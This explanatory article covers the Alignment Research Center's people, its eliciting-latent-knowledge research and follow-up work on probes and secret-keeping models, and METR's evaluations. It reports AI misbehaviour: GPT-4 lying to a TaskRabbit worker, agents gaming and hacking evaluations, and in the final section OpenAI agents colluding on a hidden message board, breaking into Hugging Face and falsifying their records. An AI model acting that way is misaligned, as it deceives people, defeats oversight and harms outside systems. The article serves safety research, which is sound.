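# The Alignment Research Center's influence on AI safety

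## What ARC is and where its people went

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded it in April 2021. It has always been small, with five full-time researchers in September 2026, but it has had an outsized influence on AI safety. Other groups took up a research problem it posed, its former evaluation team now tests leading models, and the large AI companies have a type of safety policy it helped shape. Some of its people have also taken posts in government and on a company board.

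Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend. This is separate from competence, so an aligned model can still add up a column of figures wrongly. A model is misaligned if it works out that its total is wrong but reports it anyway because a confident answer earns a better score.

### A small theory group

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that the second one rates highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. If people can't check a model's work, RLHF could reward answers that merely look right. ARC's research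 starts roughly from this problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on misalignment in 2021, when models were mostly too weak to show it in a serious form. ARC expects current training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Developers might adapt before anything terrible happens, but the risk would be lower if they already had a method that keeps working as models grow. ARC's researchers therefore reject a proposed method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to eventually fail, usually without building anything. This lets them get through many ideas quickly, but they concede that it may also lead them to miss methods that would work because of some structure real networks happen to have.

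Christiano was ARC's only member for its first months. By early 2022 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more, according to its notice *ARC is hiring!* Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave it $265,000 that March. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it $1.25 million. After the exchange collapsed, ARC said it would return that money.

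Also in 2022, Beth Barnes came from OpenAI to start ARC Evals, a team that tested existing models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2023, the team became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit. The theory group stayed at ARC and paused hiring the following month.

### Christiano in government

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025. On 16 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named Christiano its head of AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes the job as designing and running tests of the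 most capable models, mainly for abilities that bear on national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks.

The appointment had drawn objections before it was official. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. The complaints were that NIST had rushed the hiring, and that Christiano's ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Many of its members put preventing an AI catastrophe near the top of the list.)

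The report rested on at least two anonymous sources. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated the story a week later as a brewing mutiny, but it cited VentureBeat, so it isn't independent confirmation. When the appointment became official in April, reporters could find no NIST employee saying publicly that they might leave, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Some people at NIST were probably unhappy, but there is no public information on how many were or whether anyone resigned.

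Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists gave the main reply on the record, telling VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. But Kaushik also said that an evaluation programme for hypothetical risks was uncharted territory for a measurement agency, that the scientists' apprehension was understandable, and that losing them would be a shame. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the mistake was the executive order itself, which had directed NIST toward what Bender called fantasy scenarios, an objection that doesn't depend on Christiano's qualifications.

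Little is publicly known about what Christiano changed in his government job. His website describes the role as technical lead, first at the Safety Institute and then at CAISI, so the job continued through a change of administration. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with work on evaluating frontier models and mitigating their risks. Both accounts describe his duties, but neither identifies a test, guideline or decision that would have been different with someone else in the post. The strongest case for influence is circumstantial. ARC had recently built one of the first outside teams for testing frontier models when the government gave ARC's founder the job of testing them, and he presumably brought some of that experience with him.

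Christiano's title has also been overstated. The interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces him as a former head of the whole institute, but its director was Elizabeth Kelly.

### Back to ARC, and onto OpenAI's board

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he saw its research as the single most promising backup if existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He put the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. He kept a government role, advising CAISI one day a week.

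A third post followed within weeks. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. On the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC, he is only a non-voting observer. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described this as joining both boards, which overstates it.)

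In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control very soon, and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", for example by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

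That disclaimer matters because the appointment was also useful to OpenAI. A board member well known for worrying about AI looks reassuring whether or not he changes anything. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that the company was under renewed scrutiny after its agents had broken out of their restraints and into outside computer systems.

The committee has considerable formal power. When OpenAI made it independent, the company said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware later made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. A member can question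 the company's safety case before a launch and argue for holding a model back, but OpenAI's description doesn't include any power for one member to stop a release alone.

So far the visible result is Christiano's public statements. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also argued that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people share the view, and did not say where anyone at OpenAI stood on it. A sitting board member's freedom to say this openly has some value, but it is not evidence about what the board has done.

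It is unclear how much of Christiano's career to credit to ARC. His work on RLHF came before ARC existed, and both the U.S. Department of Commerce and the OpenAI Foundation cited it when they appointed him. He would probably have been a candidate for senior posts even if he had never founded ARC. ARC's clearest contribution was its evaluation work, which the Commerce Department also listed among his qualifications and which closely matched the government job. He shares the credit for that work with Barnes, who built the team.

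### Other staff

No complete record exists of who has worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and where they went next. Its team page lists only current staff, and its blog names several visitors and collaborators without giving their later employers, so only a few moves can be confirmed.

Barnes came to ARC from OpenAI, as did Jacob Hilton, who had worked there on RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, which trains new safety researchers. Hilton was ARC's executive director before Christiano's return and has been its vice president of research since August 2026. ARC's best-known people mostly arrived with experience from a leading laboratory, so their expertise should not be credited to ARC.

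Mark Xu, ARC's second researcher, is an example of how poor the record is. Xu's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, still lists ARC as Xu's workplace, but ARC's September 2026 team page does not include Xu. Neither page mentions a new job.

David Matolcsi's departure is the best documented. Matolcsi, a mathematician, spent 15 months at ARC and by 2025 had moved to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, where he works on enforcement. In his post *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he wrote that he had doubted ARC's research agenda from the beginning. He spent most of his time there asking Christiano and Xu whether the agenda wasn't clearly impossible, and neither side persuaded the other. He stayed partly because he thought a mathematician with weak coding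 skills had nowhere else to go in AI safety. He then spent his afternoons for some months reading widely across the field, applied for jobs, and got offers from the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute.

His move from ARC to a regulator is a real but odd example of ARC's influence. By his own account, the useful asset was knowing the field and the people in it. ARC gave him time to acquire that knowledge, but its research ideas seem to have played no part in the new job. He has not described any enforcement decision as his own, so his effect on European regulation is as hard to trace as Christiano's on American testing.

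### One small circle

The case for moves like these is that very few people have the relevant knowledge, and that it does the most good where decisions are made. For example, when OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent, the members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Kolter, the only machine-learning researcher. Someone who has spent a decade studying how alignment might fail is likely to ask questions that the other members would not.

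The worry is that the same few people have roles in AI companies, government and the nonprofits that research AI safety. Christiano now runs a research nonprofit, advises the government's AI testing centre and helps to oversee OpenAI. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose that company's board, and in 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, is on the technical staff of METR. One of ARC's other two board members, Buck Shlegeris, wrote a 2018 paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are not secret and do not show that anyone has acted improperly.

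Part of the problem is an ordinary conflict of interest, for which the usual remedy is recusal. The OpenAI Foundation stated that Christiano, in his government role, will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This strict rule is probably right, but it prevents the government from using his expertise in evaluating models, which is the work it originally hired him to do.

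Recusal doesn't correct shared assumptions. If a researcher, an outside tester, an official and a board member all learned the subject from the same few colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and all four may miss the same error. Critics of effective altruism cited by VentureBeat make a related complaint, that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and everyday cybersecurity failures.

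Matolcsi's case is some evidence that the circle is not closed. He argued at length that ARC's agenda was probably unsound, and the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directed readers to his critique. But he was disputing ARC's methods, and he left for another job in AI safety. Bender objected to the premise that a standards agency should spend its effort on such scenarios at all, and nobody whose move from ARC is on record appears to share that objection.

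## A research problem others took up: eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's best-known research is on a problem it hasn't solved. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report its latent knowledge, which is information it uses internally but doesn't necessarily put in its answers, including when people can't check what it reports. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, arises because a model trained with RLHF can do well by predicting what people will believe, whether or not it is true.

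### The vault and the diamond

In the report's example, an AI system runs a vault to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow what the vault's many sensors and mechanisms are doing. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system picks actions whose videos they would approve of.

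This goes wrong if the system finds actions that make the video look good without keeping the diamond safe. For example, it might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the picture somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the video don't. They could add more cameras, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera.

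ARC proposed adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the information in the predictor's calculations into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video.

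If people train the reporter on 10,000 scenes and judge them all correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator would both score 100%, so people couldn't tell from the scores which one they had. Yet in the scene with the picture in front of the lens, the direct translator would answer that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator would answer that it is safe. If people had mislabelled 50 of the training scenes, the direct translator would score 99.5% and the human simulator would still score 100%, so training would favour the human simulator.

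### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC approaches ELK as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the scenes truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would mislabel some of these scenes. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would perform perfectly in training but fail when the AI uses some fact of physics that no human knows.

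The builder can then give people AI assistants to help them learn such facts. But producing science that people understand might take far more computation than training the predictor, in which case the predictor would still know things that its overseers don't. This is the hard case of ELK, where the model's knowledge doesn't fit into human concepts and a reporter that imitates the best available human judgement gives the same answers as an honest one on every example that anyone can label.

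In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 197 proposals arrived by the deadline, and ARC awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC had counterexamples for the main families of proposals.

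Sam Marks's winning entry suggested that training penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and a viewer notices nothing. A direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that the predictor might represent the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

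The contest probably had more influence through the people it engaged than through their proposals. Marks later worked at Anthropic on extracting secrets from language models. Vikrant Varma, who shared a prize, co-wrote the main critique of an early ELK method, and Jacob Hilton, another winner, went on to run ARC. Some of them would have worked on similar problems anyway.

### Looking for truth inside language models

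Researchers elsewhere turned ELK into something they could test. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside a model without giving their method any correct answers. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", made one copy ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) for each copy. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each copy a probability of being true. The probe's training minimises

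$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

where $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" copy. The left-hand term is small if the two add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term is small if one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Across ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. These averages exclude one of the six models, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test data. The results with misleading prompts were more interesting for ELK. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not.

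This looked like a start on a reporter that needs no human labels. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, can satisfy the formula perfectly. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added.

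In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. This is a small version of the human simulator. They expected later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows, and they seem to have been right so far. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested newer prompting and probing methods on data with prominent features unrelated to truth. All of them performed worse, and combining several predictors fixed only part of the problem.

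Methods that use some correct labels do better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt included the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it included "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, the models raised the first digit of the sum by one for Bob. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the untruthful and truthful settings, and 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. A separate detector, trained only on normal behaviour, flagged Bob's answers with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

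EleutherAI, the open research group behind much of this work, credits ARC on its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, with identifying the problem. These results are encouraging, but they were obtained under three conditions, none of which holds in the hard case: the experimenters knew every answer, Bob's errors followed rules that a person could write down, and the models had learned the correct answers in a form close to the human one.

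### Secrets, and activations turned into text

By 2025, language models were good enough for researchers to train them to keep secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another answers questions as though the user is a woman, but denies knowing this if asked. A second language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

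Reading the model's internals helped the auditor, but it worked better for the researchers to write the opening of the model's answer themselves. Given "My secret is:", the model would often complete the sentence with the secret. This is useful for auditors who can't see inside a model, but it may have worked mainly because the training in secrecy was shallow, in which case it may be less useful for questioning a model that is deceptive for its own reasons.

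A newer approach trains one language model to describe another's activations in words, which is close to building a reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about activations it was given, and tested it on tasks such as recovering secret words. Reliability is the main weakness. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reported that the answers could be vague or made up, and that their improvements to the training raised capability only marginally. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the best guide to confidence in free-text answers was how often they agreed when the question was asked twenty times. This helps with random errors but not with a human simulator, whose answers would agree every time even when they were wrong.

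Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models. One describes an activation in words, the other rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards a close match. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions are readable and informative but include false claims about the text that produced the activations, and more training did not make these claims rarer.

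The largest family of prize-winning ELK proposals in 2022 had almost the same design. These proposals rewarded the reporter if a second AI found its answers useful, typically for guessing the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could pass information to the second AI through its phrasing, or through its answers to questions that people can't check, without telling people the truth. There is no sign that this causes the false claims in Anthropic's descriptions, but it is a reason to doubt that a close match proves a description is honest, especially for more capable models. Interpretability researchers had their own reasons to build such tools, so ARC probably deserves more credit for anticipating the difficulty than for the tools.

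Many papers now use the name ELK for an easier problem. *MechELK* (2026), for example, measures success on benchmarks with answer keys, including 817 questions about common misconceptions. Only a few papers address the hard case directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the problem and derives impossibility results from that definition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that treats "this is true" and "a person would say this" as different kinds of statement, so that a user can ask for the former. This addresses the human simulator problem fairly directly, but the paper concedes that the system could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

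*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also starts from the two reporters. Its approach is to train a model under many levels of oversight, in the hope that the model will generalise to an ideal overseer absent from training. This may well work in practice, but it would not count as a solution under ARC's method, because the training data doesn't rule out the model learning something else.

### From explanations to estimates

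ARC itself stopped looking for a better way to train the reporter and set out to explain why networks behave as they do. After the contest, it published a paper on formalizing the "presumption of independence", a problem it then considered central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a reason they aren't. Mathematicians often reason this way when they have no proof, and ARC wanted a formal version that a computer could apply to neural networks. It called the results heuristic explanations.

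In the vault example, such an explanation might be that the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one in the room. A computer could then flag any scene in which the camera shows a diamond for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It is the part of the plan closest to ELK and also the least developed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, says it is mostly "on the back burner" and that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

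Most of the current work is on mechanistic estimation, which means predicting how a network behaves by analysing its computation instead of running it on many samples. The motivation is that sampling is an inefficient way to measure rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million runs. If $p$ is the probability of failure and $n$ the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the true value, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs. At that failure rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. If the model also behaves well whenever it detects a test, no number of test runs would reveal the failure.

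A mechanistic estimate must not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this by asking whether numbers below $2^{30}$, roughly a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. If an even count scores +1 and an odd count −1, and 1,000 checked numbers give 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, sampling puts the average for the full range at 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that even and odd counts balance out and that one number's result gives no information about another's. It therefore applies the surplus of 40 only to the checked numbers, which makes the average 40 divided by roughly a billion, or almost zero.

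ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there is a mechanistic method of making such estimates that does at least as well as sampling with the same computation, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, spread and finer features of the resulting distribution at each layer. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

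Random networks, however, do nothing useful, and therefore nothing dangerous. Training gives a network structure, and an estimator that ignores the structure will get the answer wrong. ARC plans to watch a network as it trains, record new structure as it appears, and give it to the estimator as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The step is hard even for tiny networks. ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of small models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a short list. ARC's researchers could not fully explain some that had only a few hundred parameters, compared with trillions in leading models.

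### Is the plan sound?

Matolcsi, the mathematician who left ARC for the European AI Office, objected that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, for example, so any explanation of the model has to take that pairing as given. ARC would then need a rule for which facts can be taken as given. If "the model behaves nicely when asked" could be one of them, the explanation would be useless for safety, because it would fit a deceptive model just as well.

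He also thought that the search for explanations could be wasted on things the model doesn't know. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search that rewards good explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

In 2025 ARC's replies conceded a good deal, including that no realistic application could avoid the question of brute facts. Its bolder 2026 answer is that everything a network does as pure computation should have an explanation, and only facts about the outside data may go unexplained. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact of that kind, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not accept it. This answer is better because ARC can test much of it on networks with fully specified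 inputs. But it also makes the job larger, as ARC acknowledges, and so far no results from a trained network of any size support it.

Christiano wants the agenda ready as a backup, whether or not it is likely to work. In *Returning to ARC* he divided most current alignment research into methods for shaping how models generalise, preventing them from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He thought that methods within each group could easily fail together, and that any delay people then gained would last months or years, too short to develop a theory from scratch.

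He gave the backup low odds. It only works if explanations are not much harder to find than the networks they explain, and he put the chance of that below 50%. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and estimated that its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If that estimate is anywhere near right, it would still be a large effect for such a small group. He also thought there was a significant chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months, that is, between February and August 2027.

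In the comments on the post, Christiano gave one of the main arguments against his own choice. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle control broadly superhuman AI, and that a takeover would happen because developers applied them badly. Someone who agrees might do more good by improving how companies use those methods.

Other interpretability researchers have been moving towards more immediate goals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's shift to tasks it can test on today's models. Anthropic reports that it increasingly applies its methods to real models. It also reports that techniques for describing the models' inner workings in plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

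This shift isn't direct evidence against ARC's approach, which seeks explanations that a computer can use, whether or not people can read them. But Christiano grouped the most ambitious interpretability research with ARC's agenda. If fewer teams attempt that research, fewer people will be working on anything like his backup.

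## From ARC Evals to METR: testing by outsiders

ARC's theorists work on methods for models that may not exist for years, but ARC Evals, the team Barnes started there, tested existing models. AI companies were already testing their own models and paying outside experts to probe them, but hardly anyone outside the companies was checking whether the newest models could escape human control. ARC Evals set out to do this, ideally before a model's release.

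### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

ARC Evals chose to test whether a model could acquire money and computers, copy itself onto those computers, and keep running when people tried to shut it down. A model that can't do this could still be dangerous, for instance by helping a criminal, but its developer can at least switch it off. Finding that a model lacks these abilities is therefore somewhat reassuring, even if nobody knows how it would behave given the chance.

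OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team access to GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them in March 2023. A language model only produces text, so the testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether it could use a rented server and a little money to earn more, set up copies of itself, and become harder to stop. They broke the problem into steps, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, writing a deceptive email to a particular person, and hiring someone for a simple errand. Researchers supervised the model's actions and carried out those it lacked the tools to do itself.

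Neither model could do it. They completed many of the steps and wrote plausible plans, but they couldn't carry the plans out reliably. The findings were limited because ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the tasks, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses) and did not test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its GPT-4 system card and called the experiments preliminary. In August 2023 the team published a fuller study, which tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers warned that such tests could not rule out that models would succeed in the near future.

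In one step that became famous, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. In the popular retelling, GPT-4 got stuck, decided to hire a human, and lied to get the CAPTCHA solved.

GPT-4 did lie, and nothing in ARC's account suggests that anyone told it to. But it couldn't browse the web, so a researcher operated the site for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed ARC's published record of the test, pointed out that the researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The episode is decent evidence that a 2023 model would deceive a stranger if that helped with its task, but poor evidence that the model could have found and hired that stranger by itself, which is closer to what ARC Evals was trying to measure.

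### The separation from ARC

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and became METR that December. METR described the split as the end of an incubation period. It also made practical sense, because a few mathematicians can do theory without anyone's permission, while an evaluation team needs engineers, a lot of computing power and access to companies' confidential information. Under the confidentiality rules that METR described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which company it belongs to, and they refer to the model by a codename.

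After the split, METR said that its earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic had been informal pilots, and that it had no formal agreement to evaluate their models. In 2025, METR told the US government that it had since tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in partnership with their developers, usually before release.

### The time horizon

The 2023 tests showed that models couldn't yet survive on their own, but gave little idea of how close they were. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, places AI agents on a scale by the length of task they can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human.

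To calculate it, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds to many hours of human work. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran 13 models released since 2019 on the same ones, and fitted a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

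Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and $b = 1$. On a 30-minute task, $t/h$ is 0.25, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. On an 8-hour task, $t/h$ is 4 and the chance is 1/5, or 20%. For someone who needs the model to succeed at least 80% of the time, the longest suitable task is therefore 30 minutes.

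METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching roughly an hour in early 2025. For models released since 2024, it has doubled around every four months. METR's chart of this trend became one of the most widely shared in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

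The chart alone doesn't support that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the common misreadings. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less time. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. Most jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring that these tasks have.

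Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

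By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

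*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

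This kind of work is harder to measure as well as harder to do. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research idea is good, and paying experts to spend weeks on a task to time them is expensive. Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

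### From testing models to examining companies

Tests of released models miss part of the risk, because companies use their strongest models internally first. In November 2025 METR announced that it would assess the danger of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

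Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some agents it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark, and they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR called for outsiders to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI let a small team investigate. The team members were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

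METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

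The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a flaw in the benchmark, many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

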